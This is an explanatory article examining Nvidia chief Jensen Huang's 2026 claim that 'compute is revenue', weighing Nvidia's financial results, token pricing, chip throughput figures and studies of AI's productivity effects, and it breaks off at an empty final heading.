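# Jensen Huang's claim that AI is already productive and that "compute is revenue"

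## What did Huang say in August 2026, and what do his terms mean?

Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, used the slogan "compute is revenue" in the company's August 2026 results. In the AI industry, "compute" means computing capacity, including the chips and the data centres that run them. Huang means that a company with more compute can sell more AI, and do so at a profit. Nvidia designs most AI chips, so the slogan also promotes its products.

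By 2026, a handful of very large cloud companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. Many investors feared a bubble, meaning investment well above what future earnings will justify, followed by a collapse. Huang replied that AI was already producing the earnings to justify the investment.

### The statement of 26 August

Huang put the claim most briefly in the results that Nvidia (2026) released on 26 August. He said that AI had reached an inflection point, that it was "doing useful work", that its tokens were "productive and profitable", and that "now, compute is revenue". A token is the small unit of text or other data that a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and AI companies commonly set their prices per token. A profitable token is therefore output that sells for more than it costs to produce. Huang did not say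 which costs he was counting, and whether tokens are profitable depends heavily on which ones are included.

He added that demand was accelerating because many companies were now driving the construction of data centres, whereas a year earlier "one lab alone" had done so. He called this "a golden age of new AI labs and startups", a remark about how many customers Nvidia has. *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, in ITPro, broadened this to a golden age for the AI industry as a whole. The slogan was also misquoted in the page title of a wire story from the Indian agency ANI, *"Compute is power, demand accelerating," says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (Times of Oman, 2026), although the story itself quoted it correctly. The error changes the meaning, because "power", unlike revenue, can't be looked up in a company's accounts.

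Huang gave a fuller version that afternoon on Nvidia's earnings call, where executives take questions from stock analysts (transcribed in *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked what would happen to demand if AI began to improve itself, or if a laboratory reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed label for AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Huang expected demand to rise further, but he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and said three things mattered more: AI now does productive and useful work, it generates profitable tokens, and with more compute the industry could generate more of those tokens and so more profit.

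That last step is more exact than the slogan, because Huang's answer to Reitzes is about the next data centre. "Compute is revenue" might be true of the existing data centres, all of them busy, even if the next one finds no customers.

### The quarter's figures

Nvidia's revenue for the three months was $96.2 billion, up 106% on a year earlier and 18% on the previous quarter. Data centres brought in $89.0 billion of it. The remaining $7.2 billion came from what the company calls edge computing, which covers personal computers, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, was 75%. Operating profit, which also subtracts research, staff and other running costs, was $63.7 billion, about two thirds of revenue.

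Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets) was much smaller, at $21.3 billion, down from $48.6 billion the quarter before. Unpaid customer bills had grown by $22.3 billion in three months. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said on the call that Nvidia had given certain creditworthy customers longer to pay for large orders.

Nvidia expected revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the next quarter. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion*, gave the forecast as $91 billion and said it beat the average analyst forecast of $103.9 billion, although $91 billion is lower. The error probably came from Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, when Kress forecast $91 billion for the quarter that Nvidia reported in August. Estrada (2026), writing for the same magazine the next morning, gave the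 correct range of $105.8 billion to $110.1 billion. In November Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion, which was above that range. Kress was then interim chief executive because Huang had stepped down.

Nvidia names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, and its fiscal years end in late January. Fiscal 2027 began on 26 January 2026, and its second quarter ran from 27 April to 26 July 2026. Fiscal 2028 is roughly the calendar year 2027.

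Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028. Huang said Nvidia had never given guidance a full year ahead. According to Kress, customers' own forecasts implied that revenue would double, but Nvidia's suppliers would allow only 70% growth. The company gave no dollar figure. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a projection of about $130 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027. Adding that to revenue from the first three quarters gives about $424 billion for the year, and 70% growth would bring annual revenue to about $720 billion.

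Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, interpreted the 70% figure as a response to critics who spoke of a bubble and of circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees customers who then buy its products. Nvidia supports some customers in this way, and Kress acknowledged on the call that some people would call this circular financing.

### From the chip to the paying user

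Nvidia's main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that performs many calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, and the same ability suits AI. Companies use them for training, which builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it, and for inference, which runs the finished model to respond to requests. Inference produces the tokens that customers pay for. Nvidia now usually sells data centres whole racks of GPUs with ordinary processors, networking equipment and software, rather than bare chips. It calls the result an AI factory, meaning a data centre seen as a plant that turns electricity into tokens for sale.

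About half of the data-centre revenue in the August quarter, $48.7 billion, came from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The other $40.3 billion came from ordinary companies, national AI projects and neoclouds, which are newer firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Many of the chips that cloud companies buy are used by frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. The labs sell subscriptions and tokens to people and businesses.

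| Who | What it sells | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker (Nvidia) | Chips, racks, networking | Manufacturing, memory, research |
| Cloud company (hyperscaler or neocloud) | Hours of computing | Nvidia's equipment, buildings, electricity |
| AI lab (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Subscriptions and tokens | Hours of computing, staff, research |
| Paying user | The goods or services of its own business | Subscriptions and tokens |

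The main purchase in each row of the table is what the row above sells. When an accounting firm subscribes to an AI assistant, its fee is a cost to the firm and revenue to the lab. The lab spends part of that fee on renting GPUs from a cloud company, which needs the revenue to cover what it paid Nvidia. The same dollar can therefore count as revenue three times, so adding those revenues together would overstate demand. Nvidia's $89.0 billion in revenue is a cost to the companies in the next row. It is good evidence that cloud companies expect to sell a lot of AI, but not that users have paid for that much.

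Nvidia and its customers also record the same purchase at different times. Huang said on Nvidia's August call that a gigawatt of data centre now costs around $60 billion, of which about $40 billion can go to Nvidia. (The industry measures big data centres by the electric power they draw, and a gigawatt is a billion watts.) Nvidia books its revenue as it delivers the equipment. The buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the equipment, and the yearly charge against profit is called depreciation. If a buyer assumed five years, a $40 billion order would reduce its profits by $8 billion a year, long after Nvidia had reported the whole sum as sales. Nvidia's accounts therefore show a boom before its customers' accounts do, but they don't show any disappointment until orders stop.

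Some of the money for chips comes from outside token sales. Hyperscalers use many of the chips themselves, to rank search results or choose what to recommend, and earn the return through their existing businesses. Kress also said that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that roughly 70% of such money goes on compute. That is about $280 billion, which the companies can spend over any period they choose. A start-up can therefore pay for compute with investors' money for some time before revenue from its users covers the bill.

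### Earlier versions of the slogan

Huang made parts of this argument before he used the phrase. According to Nvidia's account of his 2025 speech at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, he predicted an AI infrastructure industry worth "trillions of dollars". In August of that year, the PYMNTS article *Nvidia CEO Huang Bets Full Stack Beats Open Source* quoted him telling investors that Nvidia had to get as much performance as possible from each unit of energy. In 2026, he emphasized the link between compute and customers' revenue.

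Huang was using the slogan by 25 February, on the call recorded in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Vivek Arya of Bank of America had pointed out that the biggest cloud companies were about to spend close to $700 billion in a year, that the spending was squeezing their cash flow, and that many investors doubted it could grow again. Huang said he was confident in their cash flow because a company cannot generate tokens without compute and cannot grow its revenue without tokens. He concluded that "compute equals revenues". Gerut (2026), covering that call, wrote that Huang had "once again" met worries about overspending with a simple response.

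The two steps do not quite establish the conclusion. They imply that revenue requires compute, but more compute raises revenue only if customers want more than existing compute can serve. Huang believed that this demand existed, and he attributed it to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, with tools, and so consume far more tokens than a single answer would. In August he said that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person's direct use of AI.

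Later on the February call, he also applied the argument to the choice of chips. Every data centre has limited electric power, so the number of tokens it can produce depends on how many its chips yield per watt, and a cloud company that picks the wrong chips gives up revenue. He developed this at length in March at Nvidia's annual GTC conference. In the keynote (transcript in Nvidia, 2026), he told an audience full of customers that tokens were their new commodity and that "compute is your revenues". He was now using the slogan as advice on which supplier to choose. In Morgan Stanley's *Jensen Huang*, the bank's write-up of a conversation with him that year, the argument extends from tokens and revenue to the GDP of whole countries.

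In May, asked on Nvidia's call whether the hyperscalers would keep raising their spending, Huang expanded the claim, saying that "compute is revenues, compute is profit". His closing remarks already contained nearly all of the August statement, including the references to productive work and profitable tokens. He repeated the slogan at Computex on 1 June. According to CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on AI infrastructure economics*, he went straight on to describe how capacity can disappoint. A data centre might take a long time to start up, produce little, have unreliable equipment or have a short useful life. He thought these differences mattered a great deal when each data centre cost $50 billion or more. He was arguing for Nvidia's quality, but he was also conceding that some compute does not produce revenue.

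### Huang's interest

After the February call, Gizmodo's *‘Compute Equals Revenues’* called the phrase Huang's new catchphrase and observed that Nvidia needs it to be true. The observation is fair, because the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is a large part of Nvidia's sales. Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If their shareholders decided that the spending would not earn a return, Nvidia would lose orders at once. Nvidia can also earn more from each gigawatt of data centre than before. By its own figures, it could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with the Blackwell generation that followed, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which it began shipping in August 2026.

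None of this makes Huang wrong, and he sees more of the market than almost anyone because every large cloud company tells Nvidia what it hopes to buy. But on the August call he mostly asserted his customers' profits without documenting them. He said that cloud companies' rentals of GPU hours were "insanely profitable, as you know", and that the labs' margins were "fantastic". The evidence has to come from the customers' accounts and from the people who use AI.

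### Four claims

The slogan combines several claims, and one can be false while another is true. One claim is that AI does work worth paying for. Chip sales cannot prove this, because companies buy chips, and even subscriptions, in the hope of benefits they have not yet had.

Another claim is that the tokens are profitable, which depends on whose profit is counted and which costs are deducted. A lab may earn a healthy gross margin on each answer it sells and still make an operating loss after paying to train its next model. Labs and start-ups often quote annualised revenue, which is usually one recent month's revenue scaled up to a year. Cloud companies point to their backlog, the sales they have contracted but not yet delivered, which Kress put at more than $2 trillion across the industry. Neither figure measures profit, and how much of the backlog becomes revenue depends on whether customers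 can meet their commitments.

"Compute is revenue" also implies that adding compute causes a company's revenue to rise. Compute and revenue growing together would not be enough to show this, since a company that expects more sales will also order more chips.

Huang made his boldest claim, about payback, in his last answer on the August call. He said he had heard "the other day" that data centres costing some $50 billion were returning the investment in less than a year. He named neither the source nor the data centres. His other claims could all be true of a data centre that never earned back its cost. It could produce useful output, make a margin on every token and bring a rise in revenue when it opened, but still wear out or fall behind newer chips before it had paid for itself.

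## How is computing capacity supposed to turn into revenue?

Several steps lie between a working chip and a paid bill, and "compute is revenue" skips most of them. For a company that sells tokens, one multiplication puts them back:

Yearly revenue = power × tokens per unit of energy × time in use × share of output sold × price per token

Compute accounts for the first two factors and part of the third, and the others depend on customers and competitors. Because the factors multiply, a data centre that doubles its power while its price per token halves earns the same revenue as before.

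### The five factors

Power is the electricity available to the machines, measured in megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt). Utilities, planning authorities and builders decide how much there is and when it arrives. Huang said on Nvidia's August call that securing land, power and a building often takes two or three years, so an operator can't add much power in response to one good quarter.

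Tokens per unit of energy measures how much output the machines get from that electricity. Engineers usually quote it as tokens per second per megawatt, or "throughput per megawatt". Nvidia and rival chip designers have the most influence over it, but it also depends on the operator's software and the choice of model, since a larger model generally needs more calculation for each token.

Time in use is the part of the year in which the machines produce tokens for users. Breakdowns and slow starts reduce it. Training also reduces it, because machines training a lab's next model aren't producing tokens to sell. Labs sell only a share of their output, since they give some tokens to free users and use others for their own research.

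The seller sets the price per token, but competitors limit what it can charge. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a model that doesn't improve. A lab that wants to hold its price therefore has to keep improving its models.

For example, one megawatt of machines producing 100,000 tokens per second would make about 3.2 trillion tokens if it ran nonstop for a year. If the machines were busy 90% of the time and customers bought 80% of the output at $5 per million tokens, revenue would be about $11 million a year.

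A cloud company that rents out chips can calculate its annual revenue by multiplying its number of GPUs by the hours in a year, the share of those hours it rents out, and the rent per GPU-hour. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that each GPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including the purchase, the building and the electricity, compared with $2.36 for the system before it. An owner that rented out 80% of its Vera Rubin hours would therefore need to charge about $4.46 per GPU for each rented hour to break even.

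During a fixed-price contract, the tenant carries the risk of unsold tokens, so the cloud company's revenue doesn't depend on token prices as long as the tenant can pay. When the contract ends, a tenant that makes its money selling tokens won't pay more for an hour of computing than it expects to earn from it. Falling token prices can therefore reduce the cloud company's revenue a few years later.

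### When more chips bring more sales

The claim that "compute is revenue" holds if customers would buy more at the current price and only a lack of capacity stops them. Suppose each megawatt earns $10 million a year when all its output sells. A company has 100 megawatts, but its customers want the output of 150. It earns $1 billion a year, and another 50 megawatts would add $500 million.

The company would have to pay for the chips, building and staff for the next 50, but its sales would stay at $1.5 billion. In the formula, the share of output sold would fall from 100% to 75%, because demand would now limit sales.

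A company with idle machines can cut its price to fill them. Whether this raises revenue depends on how much more customers buy. After a 10% price cut, the company needs to sell about 11% more tokens to earn the same revenue. It could also fill its machines by taking customers from a rival. Its revenue would then rise with every new data centre, as Huang describes, even if the industry's total revenue stayed the same or fell.

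Nvidia mostly assumes in its marketing that capacity limits revenue. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, it says that when a data centre is short of power, throughput per megawatt determines revenue and the cost per token determines the profit margin. That is correct if every token is sold and the price stays the same. Kress said in August that customers were using all of Nvidia's computing capacity in every cloud it serves, which would be good evidence of a shortage of chips to rent. But a cloud company's chips are in use whenever a tenant runs something on them, whether or not the tenant can sell the result.

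### If prices fall and machines improve

Price and output are linked because machines that make tokens more cheaply allow their owners to charge less, and competition pushes them to do so. In another illustrative example, one megawatt of old machines makes 1 trillion tokens a year. New machines then make thirty times as many tokens per megawatt, while the price per token falls to a tenth of what it was.

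| | Old machines, old price | Old machines, new price | New machines, new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per megawatt per year | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Revenue per megawatt, if every token sells | $10 million | $1 million | $30 million |

Revenue per megawatt triples on the new machines and falls by 90% on the old ones, even though the old ones work as well as before. The same market change can therefore make one company's compute far more valuable and another's far less, depending on when each bought its chips.

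The last row also depends on someone buying thirty times as many tokens from each megawatt. If the owner sells only a third of the new machines' output, it earns $10 million, the same as before the upgrade, and if it sells less than that, it earns less than before. The upgrade may still have been right, since the old machines would earn only $1 million at the new price.

Owners of old machines can recover some of the loss with better software. Nvidia reported in April 2026 that its GB300 system, launched the year before, was producing up to 2.7 times as many tokens as in its first tests six months earlier, with the same equipment and power. The cloud company Nebius achieved the 2.7-fold gain on one benchmark, so it is closer to a best case than an average. In the example, a gain of that size would lift the old machines from $1 million to $2.7 million.

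### How much more does Vera Rubin produce?

The thirtyfold gain in the example is Nvidia's figure. Kress told investors in August that Vera Rubin delivered 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, the previous generation, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. She left out the qualifier "up to", which appears in the title of the company's blog post. According to a more technical Nvidia post, the figure comes from a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, running at 160 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia took the measurements itself, using a test built by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which had not yet reviewed them.

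The number of tokens a chip produces per megawatt depends on how quickly it serves each user. An operator can process many users' requests together in a batch, which raises total output but makes each user wait longer for each token. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Some customers do pay extra for speed, but an operator would have to charge about 30 times as much per token at the fast setting to earn the same revenue from the chip.

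This trade-off can also exaggerate a new chip's advantage. At a speed that the old machine can barely reach, the old machine produces very little, so the ratio of the new machine's output to the old one's becomes huge.

The cloud company CoreWeave had advertised that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, but its comparison used a Blackwell system running software from 2025. In July, Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis repeated the comparison with up-to-date results for the GB300, a Blackwell system. They found that Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second for each user, about four times as many at 200, and 5.4 times as many at 300, the highest speed the GB300 could reach. They used CoreWeave's figures for Vera Rubin, which they could not verify.

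They also found that Vera Rubin's advantage in cost per token was a little smaller than its advantage per megawatt, because the new machines cost more to own. In Nvidia's figures, the gain in cost per token is the larger of the two.

MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides a further check. Vera Rubin first appeared there in September 2026, and Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts its performance at up to 3.7 times that of the GB300. According to the detailed results in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, that figure is for a model that reads images as well as text, under a strict limit on response time. On the language model DeepSeek R1, Vera Rubin produced about 2.5 times as many tokens per chip as the GB300 under a strict limit and about 1.75 times as many with no limit. These were preview entries, and because they count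 tokens per chip, the gain per megawatt is smaller if a Vera Rubin chip draws more power than its predecessor.

Neither comparison used the long sessions that agents produce, so these results don't refute the figure of 30. Ibarra and colleagues expected Vera Rubin to do better on long sessions because it has more memory and can read it faster. It may well be 30 times better at running agents quickly. But for a company estimating revenue across all its traffic, a factor of two to four looks safer. If the gain were fourfold and prices fell tenfold, revenue per megawatt on the new machines would drop by 60%.

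### What is happening to prices

How fast prices fall depends on the test and the level of performance. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls about 13-fold a year. In a summary of its research, it gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

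These figures describe the cost of a fixed result, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs. Both can change, and the cost also falls when a small new model matches an expensive old one, even if neither model's price has changed. A seller's revenue depends on what customers buy, and many choose a better model over a cheaper version of last year's.

The prices companies actually pay have fallen more slowly. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a platform that American businesses use to manage their spending. The average price per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. At that rate, prices would fall to about a third of their starting level in a year, rather than a thirteenth. The decline was slower partly because the best models still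 accounted for 45% of usage in September.

Vera Rubin would only have to double output per megawatt, as it did in the least favourable part of the comparison by Ibarra and colleagues, for revenue per megawatt to rise by about 18% despite a 41% fall in price. On old machines with unchanged software, revenue would fall by the full 41%. Operators would also still have to sell the tokens, and at the new price they would need to sell about 69% more of them to bring in the same revenue.

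Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributed the drop to labs cutting their prices and customers moving to cheaper models. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. The best models had accounted for 53% of usage in early August. Some employers now give staff a cheaper model by default. Open and Chinese models explain little of this directly, since only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used them, but the possibility of switching to them may still hold prices down.

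OpenAI may have cut a price by 80% because its costs fell or because it was competing with Anthropic, which charged nearly twice as much on average. The cut could also mean that demand has become the limit, since a company that can sell everything it makes has little reason to cut a price so much. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company's revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July. Roytburg thought this growth came from a larger share of the market, in which case it is little evidence that the market as a whole was growing.

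The heaviest users' spending is more worrying for Huang. According to the article, the top 1% of spenders on Ramp account for about 80% of what businesses on the platform pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Prices fell faster than that, so these firms probably used more tokens, but not enough to offset the lower prices. A limit on demand would first appear this way, but the data cover a single month on one company's platform, and Kharazian himself called the drop a "crack" and not a collapse.

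### Why agents need so much compute

Huang expects agents to create the missing demand, and his estimate of 15 to 100 times the compute is based on how they work. After each step, such as a web search, an agent's model reads the result, along with the record of all the earlier steps, and decides what to do next. It may do this hundreds of times. An agent may also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

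The lower end of Huang's range has some support. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, found that agent requests consumed 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, a figure Nvidia quotes in both its posts. Huang gave no source for the upper end and said only that it depends on the problem.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that AI agents take in far more text than they produce. To build the test that Nvidia later used, they recorded 393 of their own firm's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replayed them on different chips. In the runs with DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and the median reply had 413 tokens.

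An agent that uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat will normally bring in less than 15 times the revenue, because most of what it reads at each step is text that the model has already processed. The machine can store the intermediate results and reuse them, and in these sessions stored results could cover more than 95% of the input. Rereading therefore takes much less computing than reading for the first time, and AI companies usually charge much less for it. The spread of agents may explain part of the fall in Ramp's average price, because cheap reread tokens would make up more of the total.

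Total revenue grows only if the number of tokens sold rises by a larger factor than the price falls. If a customer replaces a chat with an agent that uses 15 times as many tokens, and the average price falls tenfold, the customer pays 50% more. If the price falls thirtyfold, the customer pays half as much, and the seller needs at least twice as many such tasks to maintain its revenue.

This condition is demanding because the industry's capacity to run agents is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put that growth at 4.6-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips also have better memory and better connections between them, which matter a great deal for agents. If agents used all of that capacity and customers bought all the output, revenue would grow as long as the average price fell by less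 than 78% over the year. Prices on Ramp were falling more slowly than that, so selling 4.6 times as much output is harder than keeping prices high enough.

Customers' budgets limit how much revenue compute can bring in. Huang suggested that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. The top 1% of firms on Ramp were spending about $7,200 per employee a month, or about $86,400 a year, which is roughly a third of Huang's figure, and the amount was falling. Customers will pay for 15 or 100 times as much compute only if the agent's work is worth it to them.

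Friar said in September that she would like to stop counting tokens and have business customers pay only for completed work. Tokens would then be purely a cost to the lab, which would earn no more from an agent that used 100 times as much compute as a chat than from one that did the same job with 15 times as much. A data centre's revenue would depend on how many jobs it could finish and what each was worth to the customer.

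## Is AI doing useful work for those who pay for it?

When Huang says that AI does "productive and useful work", he could mean that people pay for it, that it gets tasks done faster or better, or that companies and whole economies produce more with it. AI companies' sales are direct evidence only that people pay. A customer who renews a subscription after a year probably gets something from it, perhaps far more than it costs. But a manager may buy AI only because a rival has it. To find out whether AI speeds up work, researchers have to compare work done with it to similar work done without it. They have done this for single tasks, companies and, more roughly, countries, and have mostly found smaller gains for companies than for single tasks, and smaller still for countries.

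### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, ran such a comparison with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 2% to 39%, so the tools of the time probably slowed these programmers down, but by an uncertain amount.

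That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar it from half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled AI out. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup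 was probably larger than the measured one. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped recruitment.)

Like sales, these refusals show that programmers value AI, but they don't show how much faster it makes them, and METR's first trial had shown that programmers' own estimates can be far off. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which could mean that AI saves a lot of time or that it mostly saves effort. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR interpreted its new data as suggesting that recent models do speed programmers up materially.

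Earlier studies found gains in other office work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised trial in which access to ChatGPT raised productivity on writing assignments, and a study that found large gains among customer-support agents at a software company.

### AI labs as their own customers

By the autumn of 2026, agents were finishing much longer pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing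 what to delegate.

A success rate of 46% also saves less time than it suggests, because someone has to check the results. Suppose each task would take a researcher three hours, and failed attempts are worthless. Before checking, the agent saves an average of about 83 minutes per task. If the researcher needs half an hour to check each result, the saving falls to about 53 minutes. If checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses about 7 minutes per task by delegating.

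OpenAI's researchers evidently think AI is worth what it costs. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than twice what Huang suggested for an engineer earning $500,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But in interviews, staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The researchers' heavy use is also weaker evidence of value for money than an outside customer's would be, because they don't pay list prices out of a budget.

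Some evidence suggests that a lab's output rises too. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no comparison group, and The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Labs are also unusual customers, since they get the best models first and employ the people who know those models best.

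### More code, but little more software

Companies that only buy AI are a better test of Huang's claim. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied software engineering at 718 of them from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do, and covered about 300 million events and 700,000 workers. Because the companies adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at adopters with changes at companies that had not adopted it, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way if neither had adopted AI.

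AI assistants, which suggest code as a person works, raised the number of lines written by about 12%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Agents raised it by 30%, and the number of code submissions by 23%. But Chen and Stratton found that the companies didn't finish significantly more software, whether measured by single pieces of work that went live or by whole projects that teams completed. For agents, they could rule out an average increase in finished software of more than 12%. They also found no sign that each piece of work had become larger, which would have hidden a gain.

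They blame code review, in which another engineer normally reads new code before it goes live. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

An invented example illustrates how much of the gain this can remove. Suppose a feature takes ten days, four to write and six to plan, review and test. If engineers write 30% faster with an agent, the writing takes about three days, and the company finishes about 10% more features a year. If the agent's code also needs half a day of extra review, the increase falls to about 4%.

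Even a few per cent more software could be worth a lot to some companies, and agents have improved since March 2026. But writing code faster won't remove the bottleneck in reviewing it. The agents would have to write code that needs less review, or companies would have to trust them to review it.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

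It is less clear that the scientists discover more. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and they spent substantial time verifying AI's output. AI makes it easier to come up with a hypothesis, but someone still has to run the experiment, and Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks have moved to the later stages of research. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well.

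A backlog still has some value, because a scientist with more hypotheses can test the most promising ones first. But it is doubtful that scientists do so, since the survey also found a tilt towards safer questions. The seven hours are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's experience with programmers gives some reason to distrust such estimates. Many of the study's authors also work for Google, which sells AI.

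Usage records give some idea of how much checking is involved in using AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance to have the answer clarified, checked or revised. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. This suggests that AI may save the smallest share of time on the work that is most valuable to a scientist, though some follow-ups will have been attempts to build on a good answer.

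### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries what AI had done for their companies. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, which made it easier to recruit real executives without paying them.

| Country | Companies using AI | Executives reporting no effect on productivity over three years | Average gain expected over the next three years |
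|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |

On average, the executives' answers implied that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years. This average is rough because the executives chose from five ranges instead of naming a figure, and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive who saw a 0.5% gain could reasonably have answered that there was no impact. Australia had the lowest adoption but the highest reported gain, 0.49%, so the number of companies using AI is a poor guide to how much they gain from it.

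Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share rose from 5% in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure for 2025 at 88% of organisations. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in timing, wording and the mix of companies surveyed. McKinsey, for instance, counted any organisation that used AI in at least one business function, which would include one where only the marketing department used it.

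Much of this use is also light. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and consisted mostly of subscriptions. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week. Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

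A 2025 MIT report became known for the gloomier figure that 95% of company pilots showed no return. A pilot failure rate is weak evidence about usefulness, however it is calculated. A company that tries 20 tools, drops 19 and does well from the last one has a 95% failure rate. A pilot can also show no return because it ended early or nobody measured the results. The finding that 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity is harder to dismiss, because they were describing whole companies over three years.

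### The customers Nvidia named

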